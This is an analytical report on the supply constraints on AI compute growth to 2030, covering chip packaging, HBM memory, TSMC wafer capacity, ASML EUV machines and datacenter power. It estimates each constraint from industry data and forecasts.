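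Packaging has been the tightest input more than once. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share dropped to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. But on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed competition from EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging process, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy wafers from TSMC.

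Packaging is nevertheless the easiest of the four inputs to expand. In 2026 TSMC is spending only 10% to 20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and similar work. CoWoS is also much simpler than making the chips themselves, according to Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. TSMC can fix a packaging shortage by nearly doubling capacity every year, so the shortage will slow GPU production but is unlikely to cap it.

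### Memory

A processor can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. One stack of HBM4, the type in Nvidia's Rubin chips, delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, by Patel's figures. Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times slower. A GPU with ordinary memory would spend much of its time waiting for data, so chip designers can't easily avoid a shortage of HBM by using something else.

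Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and that Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Nvidia was making more chips and using more memory in each one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while a B300 has 288.

The four large AI chip designers used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Part of that increase came at the expense of Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China in December 2024 alone. The controls then freed supply for American designers, but that gain can only happen once.

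Additional HBM now has to come from new factories or from production lines that make ordinary memory. HBM uses the same kind of memory cells (DRAM) but holds only a quarter to a third as much data per unit of wafer area. The 288 gigabytes in one B300 therefore displace roughly 900 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 70 to 95 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each.

Patel thought phone and PC makers would give up a lot of memory because they can't pay as much as AI companies. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales might fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be cheap phones, which contain less memory than expensive ones, so halving the number of phones would free less than half of the memory that phones use.

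The memory shortage began with low prices, which led memory makers to lose money in 2023 and build no new factories for three or four years. AI models need a lot of memory to work through long texts. Patel says this demand was foreseeable in 2024 but took about a year to raise prices. The companies needed another three to six months to start building, and a memory factory takes about two years to build. Patel therefore expected no meaningful new factory space until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, suppliers have tried to fit more equipment into existing buildings, and Micron bought a factory in Taiwan that had been making older chips.

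Even then, supply may stay tight. SK Group's chairman expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both dates could be right, because the first new factories can ease the shortage without ending it.

Memory also needs far more wafers than the processors do. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 170,000 memory wafers, 55,000 3 nm wafers and 6,000 5 nm wafers. (Chipmakers label processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes with denser transistors.) At that ratio, 100 gigawatts a year would require 1.4 million memory wafers a month. Patel says no company yet makes a million wafers a month on any single process.

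3D DRAM, a design that stacks memory cells in vertical layers, could reduce the number of wafers needed by storing much more data on each one. The industry hopes to build it by the end of the decade or early in the next, but manufacturers would have to replace much of their factory equipment, so it's unlikely to help much before 2030.

### Wafers for processors

Processor wafers were plentiful in 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM (by value) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, which are processors made at 3 to 5 nm.

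Epoch AI estimated wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price of about $17,500 to $20,000 a wafer, then adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. It used the number of chips the four designers sold, the size of the dies and the share of dies that work to calculate how many wafers the designers needed. It also allowed for the weeks between making a die and selling the finished chip. A more detailed version of the study, with slightly different delays, puts the four designers' share at 87% of packaging, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic.

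TSMC's figures suggest that AI's share of advanced logic wafers could have been higher. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of the company's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or between $21 billion and $23 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent about $15 billion on logic wafers and packaging. TSMC's figure may be higher partly because it includes chips from other designers. But even if the whole difference were extra logic wafers, AI would have used only about a fifth to a quarter of the supply of advanced wafers.

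This is why GPU output could grow so fast without many new processor factories. If AI used 12% of the advanced wafers, TSMC could in principle have increased AI chip production eightfold by converting all the lines that made chips for phones, PCs and servers. It would also have needed enough packaging and memory for the additional AI chips, so those two inputs limited how fast output could grow.

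Nvidia's move to newer chips has used up much of this room. Its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are made on the 5 nm family of processes, while Rubin uses 3 nm, which until recently was used mostly for Apple's chips. Patel says that Apple is moving to 2 nm and that most of Nvidia's other datacenter chips will also be on 3 nm by the end of 2026. The podcast's host cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have more than 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027.

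TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much room remains. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm chips brought in 33% of its wafer revenue, or about $13 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 650,000 wafers, or 2.6 million a year. The quarterly figure is roughly twice that of a year before, though price rises may account for part of the increase. Patel expected the US to add about 20 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in 2026. Twenty gigawatts of Rubin systems would take 1.1 million 3 nm wafers, or about 42% of TSMC's yearly rate. That leaves room to grow by a factor of about 2.4 on the process Nvidia now needs, down from a factor of eight in 2025.

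Patel seems to have overstated the limit when he said it was "sort of impossible" to shift any more capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Smartphones still provided 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 29% in 2025. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. But buyers could no longer count on spare wafers. When Google asked for more capacity for its TPUs in late 2025, TSMC could offer only about 5% to 10% more for 2026, according to Patel.

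### How fast TSMC is building

TSMC's capital spending was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it raised that year's budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it kept that budget but raised its sales growth forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Spending therefore grew 37% in 2025 and will grow about 52% in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that raising capital spending by 50% a year might let TSMC's capacity grow by 27% a year, and TSMC's spending growth is now close to that 50%. Growth may slow, however. The October report gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027, only 21% more than in 2026, although UBS expects $90 billion. TSMC also said that the same number of wafers requires substantially more investment at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and will require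 even more at A14, the generation after 2 nm.

TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026. New 3 nm factories should start production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter, and in Japan and at a second Tainan site in 2028. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. It also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, though phone chips will need part of it.

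Patel estimates that building a factory takes two to three years. TSMC estimates that developing its new A14 process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven. Customers who offer money today can therefore speed up factories that are already planned, but a new project will add little output before 2029.

TSMC could start more factories than it does, but it holds back because it worries about overestimating demand. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it", and warned that careless investment would be "a big disaster". Wei spent months questioning cloud companies about their profits from AI. In July Wei joked that each customer is truthful about how many chips it needs but the total is still wrong, because several customers may be planning for the same sales. TSMC therefore checks the progress of datacenters and their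 power supply, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

This caution makes sense for TSMC, which would be left with expensive factories if demand fell. It also affects which customers get wafers. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary server processors, whose demand is steadier than that of AI chip makers. Nvidia got around this by ordering earlier than Google and Amazon did and by making commitments it could not cancel.

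In January, TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced processors, expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a "mid-to-high fifties" percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. In July, Wei said the rate would be higher but gave no number. At the January rate of 55% to 59%, revenue would grow nine- to tenfold in five years, which is about one order of magnitude rather than several. Better chips would add to the growth in compute.

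Jensen Huang has similarly said that Nvidia's demand alone may require TSMC to double its capacity over a decade. That is growth of about 7% a year, slightly below the 8% a year at which TSMC's total capacity grew from 2014 to 2023. But Nvidia used only about 7% of the advanced logic supply in 2025, so if all the added capacity went to Nvidia, it would have well over ten times as many wafers.

In October 2026, TSMC's Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while the company expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

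### EUV machines

New processor and memory factories both need ASML's EUV machines. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Mirrors use this light to project the chip's pattern from a stencil onto the wafer. The stencil and wafer accelerate very rapidly in opposite directions, and each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nm.

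Patel argues that these machines will be the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029, and calculates how much they allow. The calculation starts with the 55,000 3 nm wafers in one gigawatt of Rubin systems. Each has about 20 layers that need EUV, so they take 1.1 million passes through a machine. The 5 nm wafers and the memory bring the total to about two million, which implies about five passes for each memory wafer. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

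**2 million passes ÷ (75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9) ≈ 3.4 machines**

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of AI chips produced per year. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines. ASML could make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expected a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough to produce 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

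Patel said that some of these assumptions were simplifications. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the ratio of 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

| Assumption | New AI chips a year by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 200 GW |
| Machines delivered during 2030 are not yet running | 170 GW |
| ASML raises output by 30% in 2027 and again in 2028, then holds it steady | 225 GW |
| Machines delivered from 2026 on are 50% faster than older ones | 260 GW |
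| AI gets only half of the machines | 100 GW |

The second row matters because ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and then rebuilds it at the customer's factory over many months.

The third row reflects news since the interview. ASML had planned to add 30% more capacity in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If this applies to the number of EUV machines, output would reach about 118 in 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected it to pass 100. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ASML said even this would not fully meet demand, and began looking for ways to expand further in 2028 and beyond. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Still, the extra machines raise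 the 2030 limit by only about an eighth, because most of the machines in use by then will come from earlier or already planned production.

ASML may also fall short of its plans. It once aimed for the capacity to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, but Patel put its 2026 capacity at about 70. Weak demand may explain part of the shortfall, since memory makers stopped building factories in the meantime.

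Faster machines could raise the limit further. Patel noted that today's machines are more than twice as capable as the first ones, and that ASML is working on a light source with twice the power, but he left both improvements out for simplicity. Other changes could offset some of the gain. For example, newer processes may need more EUV layers on each wafer. TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA EUV, ASML's next generation of machines, until 2030.

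The most important assumption is the share of EUV machines used for AI chips. Phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers need advanced chips too, so 200 gigawatts is an upper bound. Patel thought OpenAI's goal of about a gigawatt a week, or 52 gigawatts a year, was possible within that limit. But it would take a quarter of the world's EUV capacity, and Patel thought the supply chain couldn't possibly build enough to give all the leading AI companies what they wanted.

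### Why money does not quickly buy more machines

An EUV machine costs $300–400 million, so the 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion. The finished datacenter costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford to pay ASML twice as much. ASML has chosen to raise its prices more slowly than its machines improve, and charging more would not enable it to build many more machines in the next few years.

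The parts come from more than 10,000 suppliers, and some of these suppliers rely on a few highly specialised workers. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors, and Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Carl Zeiss work on them. ASML can't train more of these workers in a few months. It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, but its suppliers have to grow too.

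Many suppliers also doubt that demand will keep rising. According to Patel, each company in the supply chain builds somewhat less than its customers say they need, and the shortfall grows further down the chain. Nvidia might plan for slightly fewer chips than OpenAI wants, and a company that makes parts for ASML might plan for half as many. It takes years of rising orders to convince suppliers, and those who remember earlier slumps have good reasons to wait.

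The podcast's host suggested making AI chips in older factories. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the A100, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process. If 7 nm capacity is about as large as 3 nm capacity, a modern design on the old process might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Patel agreed that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but thought the comparison understated the old process's disadvantage. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one, so putting less computing power on each chip reduces speed by more than the difference in FLOP/s.

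For example, Patel said that Blackwell can serve some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, far more than the difference in FLOP/s. But Hopper and Blackwell are made with the same family of processes, so the gap comes mainly from packaging, networking and design, which engineers could partly copy on older chips. Patel's point that some of Rubin's features wouldn't work at 7 nm is a stronger argument against relying on older processes. Older factories could provide extra compute, but their chips would use a lot of electricity, and they can't replace new factories.

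### Other chipmakers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips, so its rivals start from a small base. Samsung can invest its large profits from memory, and Intel has US government support. Wei argued that a customer needs two to three years to design a chip for a new supplier's process and another one to two years to reach volume production. By that estimate, a company that switched in 2026 would get few chips before 2029. Wei benefits if customers stay with TSMC, but Patel also described both rivals as less capable.

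Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have announced a much larger project, called Terafab, with a goal of a million wafers a month. If these were all 3 nm wafers and memory production kept up, a year's output would be enough for almost 220 gigawatts of Rubin systems. That output would also require about 400 EUV machines, more than chipmakers had worldwide in early 2026. Patel thought Musk could put up the building in a year or two but would struggle to develop a manufacturing process. By October 2026, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but insisted on running any shared factory itself.

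Samsung, Intel and Terafab would all have to buy EUV machines from ASML, so they would compete with TSMC for the same limited supply. They may still help increase chip output, because TSMC is cautious about ordering machines and a rival that orders more gives ASML a reason to expand.

Chinese chipmakers are the exception because ASML doesn't sell them EUV machines. They make 7 nm chips with ASML's older lithography machines, and are trying to replace these with Chinese ones. Patel expected China to have fully domestic versions of the older machines by 2030, and guessed that it might make about 100 of them a year. Patel also expected China to have a working EUV machine by then, but not to be mass-producing them, since ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. China could therefore add a lot of capacity in the 2030s, but probably little at the leading edge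 before then.

### Which shortage comes next

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast can now be compared with two years of expansion.

| Input | Assumed in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 60% growth a year in 2025 and 2026 | About 87% in 2025, with about 43% expected in 2026 |
| HBM | 45% to 60% growth a year | Sales up 94% in 2025, partly through costlier types of memory |
| Advanced logic wafers | Plentiful, with two million H100s needing about 5% of capacity | AI used 10% to 12% in 2025, and 3 nm was short in 2026 |
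| TSMC's capital spending | 50% growth a year as a fast case | 37% in 2025, about 52% in 2026 |

Packaging and memory supply grew more than Epoch AI expected, which helps explain why GPU output grew near the top of its forecast range. Epoch AI correctly predicted that processor wafers would not be the limit at first, but spare wafer capacity is running out sooner than its long-term forecast suggested.

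In late 2026, packaging, 3 nm wafers and memory are all in short supply. The memory shortage will probably take the longest to fix. TSMC can expand packaging within a year or so, and its first new 3 nm factory should open in the first half of 2027, but substantial new memory factories won't open until late 2027 or 2028. Patel named factory space in general as the main limit for 2026 and 2027, because the industry has nowhere to put more equipment.

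Once those factories are ready, they will need EUV machines. The next table estimates when the supply of these machines will limit chip output. It starts from the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the US to add in 2026, so it understates the world's total. It assumes that the amount of AI compute produced annually keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that energy efficiency improves by 29% a year, so the power those chips draw grows about 1.94-fold a year. The limit comes from Patel's counts of EUV machines, with a steady increase between 2027 and 2030.

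| Year | New AI chips if growth continues | EUV limit with every machine making AI chips | Share of machines AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 99 GW | 20% |
| 2027 | 39 GW | 121 GW | 32% |
| 2028 | 75 GW | 146 GW | 51% |
| 2029 | 146 GW | 173 GW | 84% |
| 2030 | 283 GW | 200 GW | over 100% |

AI would need half of the world's EUV machines in 2028 and more than all of them in 2030. This agrees with Patel's view that lithography becomes the main limit in 2028 or 2029. ASML's expansion plans would delay that by less than a year. The table assumes every chip needs as much EUV work per gigawatt as Rubin. Faster machines or 3D memory would make lithography the main limit later, and chips that gain efficiency by using more silicon would make it the main limit sooner.

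Epoch AI's central path from 2024 fits within this limit. In the simplified version given earlier, factories make about 300 million H100-equivalents in 2030. xAI's Colossus, which is mostly H100s, runs about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If chips in 2030 are five times as efficient, 300 million would need about 75 gigawatts, a little over a third of the limit. But the top of Epoch AI's range, with output growing 2.9-fold a year, would need about 300 gigawatts in 2030. That would require much faster machines, or many more of them, than ASML plans to build.

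Output could continue to grow after reaching the limit, but more slowly. With 100 new machines a year and about 700 in use, the number in use would grow by about 14% a year. If chips also became 29% more efficient each year and needed no extra EUV work, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, and each further order of magnitude would take about six years. Nesov and the LessWrong commenter reached similar long-run rates by other methods.

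## Electric power and datacenter construction

A finished GPU adds no compute until someone installs it in a building with enough electricity and cooling. One of Nvidia's Blackwell racks holds 72 GPUs and draws about 130 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. An ordinary server room can't supply that much power to a single rack or remove the heat. The power draw of AI servers also swings repeatedly by more than half their rated power within a second, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

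### From chip power to facility power

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that a datacenter needs about 1,700 watts for each one. Epoch AI has also broken down this overhead for the GB200, the version of Blackwell in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The other parts of the server add 53% to the power of the GPUs, network switches and management computers add another 14%, and cooling and electrical losses add 40% on top of that:

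**1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44**

The GPUs therefore use only about 41% of the power. The table applies the same factor to the A100 and the GB200, which are rated at 400 and 1,200 watts.

| GPU | Power per GPU, all included | GPUs per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 980 W | 1.02 million | 0.32 million |
| H100 | 1,700 W | 0.59 million | 0.59 million |
| GB200 | 2,930 W | 0.34 million | 0.86 million |

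With each new generation of GPUs, a gigawatt powers fewer GPUs but provides more computing. Real sites differ from these averages. By this method, the GPUs in xAI's first Colossus datacenter should need about 430 megawatts, but Epoch AI puts the site at 350 megawatts.

Published power figures for datacenters often cover only "IT power", which leaves out cooling and electrical losses. To get a facility's total power, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

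### The first gigawatt datacenters

Three sites had probably passed one gigawatt of facility power by November 2026. The IT power figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The computing power figures are Epoch AI's June forecasts for dates between June and November.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
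|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1.3 GW | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | 1.0 million |

About a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so any one of these sites could still be below a gigawatt. Abilene has the computing power of about 400,000 GB200s. New Carlisle gets less computing from each gigawatt because it runs Amazon's Trainium chips.

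All three sites went up quickly. The New Carlisle site was corn and soybean fields in early 2024, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. It had about 300,000 H100-equivalents running in June 2025 and reached 1.1 gigawatts by May 2026. Construction at Abilene began in June 2024, and the first buildings were running 15 months later.

Quartz (2026) reported that Colossus 2 was aiming to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, which would have been the fastest of any site. It seems to have missed that target, because in April 2026, 14 months after Epoch AI's records for the site begin, it had 560,000 H100-equivalents, enough to use about 650 megawatts. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

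Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single datacenter site has doubled every ten months. The sites now under construction imply slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times New Carlisle's power in November 2026, which implies a doubling about every 16 months.

### Cannell's gigawatt estimate

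In 2023, jacob_cannel estimated that a one-gigawatt power plant could run a datacenter of roughly a million GPUs, and that the datacenter would cost more than $100 billion.

A gigawatt can power about a million A100 GPUs. It can power only about a third as many current GPUs, but together they do 2.7 times as much computing as the A100s.

Cannell's minimum cost estimate was two to four times the real cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Servers get about 63% of a facility's power, so a one-gigawatt facility would cost about $28 billion. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the cost of the 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle datacenter at $35 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Patel estimates about $50 billion per gigawatt for newer systems.

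His cost and power figures fit different chips. A million GB200s would cost about $80 billion, which is near his figure, but they would draw 2.9 gigawatts. A million A100s would need only one gigawatt, but they would cost about $20 billion at $20,000 each, the price implied by Aschenbrenner's estimate for GPT-4's cluster.

Cannell was right that nobody could have built such a datacenter in 2023, because a million GPUs was more than Nvidia's flagship output for a year. But by 2025, Nvidia took only about five weeks to sell as many GPUs as Abilene holds. Within about three and a half years of his comment, three companies that had no such site were each running one.

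### AI's total power capacity

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the datacenter.

The world's AI power capacity has been roughly doubling every year. AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and chips become about 29% more efficient each year, so power capacity should have doubled again, to about 60 gigawatts. The US share is less certain, but in a 2025 study with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Epoch AI assumed it was half, which would now be about 30 gigawatts.

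Forecasts for 2030 are hard to compare because some cover all datacenters, and some give yearly electricity use instead of capacity. The table converts yearly use into average power.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | AI capacity worldwide | over 100 GW |
| RAND, 2025 | AI capacity worldwide | up to 327 GW |
| IEA, April 2026 | All datacenters worldwide | 950 TWh, or 108 GW on average |
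| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | All US datacenters | 649 TWh, or 74 GW on average |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | US AI capacity | 100 GW |

The RAND figure, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites, extrapolates the growth in chip supply. The Berkeley Lab estimate comes from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026). The report starts from expected shipments of computing equipment and does not model shortages of grid power, so it estimates what the chips would use if every site could get electricity. Its full range is 521 to 843 TWh.

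The IEA's forecast for AI electricity use looks low. In its scenario, AI datacenters will use an average of 54 gigawatts in 2030, about half of the total for all datacenters, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. If AI capacity is already near 60 gigawatts, average demand could pass 54 gigawatts well before 2030. The IEA argues that shortages of chips and energy equipment make faster growth less likely in the near term, but it sees room for more after 2030.

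*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) gives Epoch AI's latest figure, 100 gigawatts, which is twice what Epoch AI and EPRI had called plausible for the US a year earlier. Ostrovsky presents it as a continuation of the trend. But if the US has 30 gigawatts now, doubling every year would take it to 240 gigawatts by the end of 2029, so reaching only 100 would be a marked slowdown.

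### What delays new power

The most common obstacle is the wait for a grid connection. Before connecting a large customer, a utility has to check that its lines and power stations can handle the load, and often has to build more. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This figure overstates datacenter demand because it includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, and because developers will never build some of the projects. In Britain, 140 proposed datacenters could need 50 gigawatts, which is 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

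New power that can run day and night usually comes from gas turbines, and only a few companies make large ones. Orders rose 70% in 2025, so new buyers have to wait behind earlier ones. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a developer willing to pay for new gas or solar power could get it in three to five years, and noted that the most recent US power stations above three gigawatts had taken about five years.

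Each site also needs transformers to lower the voltage of grid power. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and buyers have often waited two years or more. The IEA expects the power density of AI servers to rise another fourfold between 2025 and 2027, which will put more pressure on makers of transformers and power electronics.

Permits can delay a site even when the power already exists. Amazon wanted to draw up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, but two utilities asked regulators to limit it to 300. They argued that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

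Labour matters most late in construction, when electricians and pipefitters finish the interior. Epoch AI assumes that a datacenter begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, with most of that time spent fitting out the building, installing racks and connecting the network. The build times of the largest sites show little sign of a labour shortage, but their owners can outbid smaller projects for workers.

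### Ways around the grid

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate power on site. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt datacenter running in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to datacenters by 2030, mostly in the US. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and changes in load. The IEA calculates that it needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the datacenter uses, which makes the turbine shortage worse. Only about a fifth of the planned on-site gas projects in the US have begun clearing land or building.

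Batteries can absorb the sudden swings in an AI datacenter's load and cover short gaps in supply. The IEA thinks datacenters could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Most of these discharge within a few hours, so they can't replace a power station through a long period of little sun or wind.

Flexible demand could free much more power. Grids are built to meet demand in the few peak hours of the year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could make room for 76 gigawatts of new demand if datacenters partly shut down during those hours, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%. For a datacenter that normally runs at full power, that cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. This seems a small sacrifice for getting connected years earlier, but the operator has to pause expensive chips at short notice, and customers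 may not accept the interruptions.

A developer can also split one training run across several sites. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, more than any single site now under construction will have. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises, Sevilla and Troynikov designed a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because linking distant sites has technical drawbacks.

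Some companies are building datacenters abroad. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 is building a Stargate site for OpenAI. Epoch AI expected the site to grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to two million in early 2028. Building there carries different risks, including war. The IEA reports that combatants have attacked datacenters in conflict zones, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

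China shows that power is of limited use without chips. Huawei's datacenter at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a region with abundant electricity, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The most ambitious proposal is to put datacenters in orbit, where solar panels can stay in almost constant sunlight. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt datacenter would need about three square kilometres of panels that convert a quarter of it. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the chips would need nearly a square kilometre of radiators at about 55°C. Nvidia's racks weigh roughly 10 kilograms per kilowatt, so a gigawatt of them would weigh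 about 10,000 tonnes and take a hundred launches of 100 tonnes each. Engineers could make the racks lighter, but they would still have to launch the panels and radiators. Orbital datacenters are therefore unlikely to add much compute before 2030. They also need as many chips as datacenters on the ground, so they help only if power is the limit.

### Local opposition

A datacenter project can face local opposition even when it has power and permits. The IEA reports that communities are opposing such projects and that concerns about electricity prices and the environment are growing.

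The evidence on whether datacenters raise electricity bills is mixed. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to datacenters. But Ostrovsky also cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study that found states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. The evidence of air pollution is clearer. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near the first Colossus site after xAI installed its gas turbines.

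Local opposition probably moves most projects elsewhere, since a developer rejected by one town can try another. It would limit the national total only if many towns, or whole states, refused new datacenters.

### Whether chips have waited for power

In autumn 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast that the company's problem was no longer a shortage of chips but a shortage of finished buildings with power. As a result, he said, Microsoft might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in.

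But the world's electricity use doesn't suggest a large stock of idle chips. The IEA's projections imply that AI datacenters used about 160 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates the power that every AI chip sold would draw at full speed. If that figure doubled from 15 to 30 gigawatts during the year, it averaged about 22, and AI datacenters used more than four-fifths of it. This is only a rough check, because the two organisations may define AI datacenters differently. Still, if a third of the chips had been in storage, the rest would have had to run above their rated power.

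In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that power would become the limit before chips did. By December 2025, it argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky reasons that electricity costs little compared with the chips, so companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power. Market analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of processor dies was limiting GPU sales.

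### Power and chips compared in gigawatts

The power that AI will need depends on how much compute grows and how long it takes, because chips become more efficient in the meantime. Starting from about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2026:

**AI power = 60 GW × growth in compute ÷ 1.29^years**

The table compares fast and slow versions of the next tenfold and hundredfold increases in the world's AI compute. The last column shows the limit on new chips, based on Patel's count of EUV machines, assuming every machine makes AI chips and 100 more machines are added each year after 2030.

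| Growth in compute | Years | AI power at the end | Added in the final year | EUV limit that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.5 | 320 GW | 150 GW | 160 GW |
| Tenfold | 4 | 220 GW | 60 GW | 200 GW |
| Hundredfold | 5 | 1,700 GW | 820 GW | 230 GW |
| Hundredfold | 10 | 470 GW | 90 GW | 370 GW |

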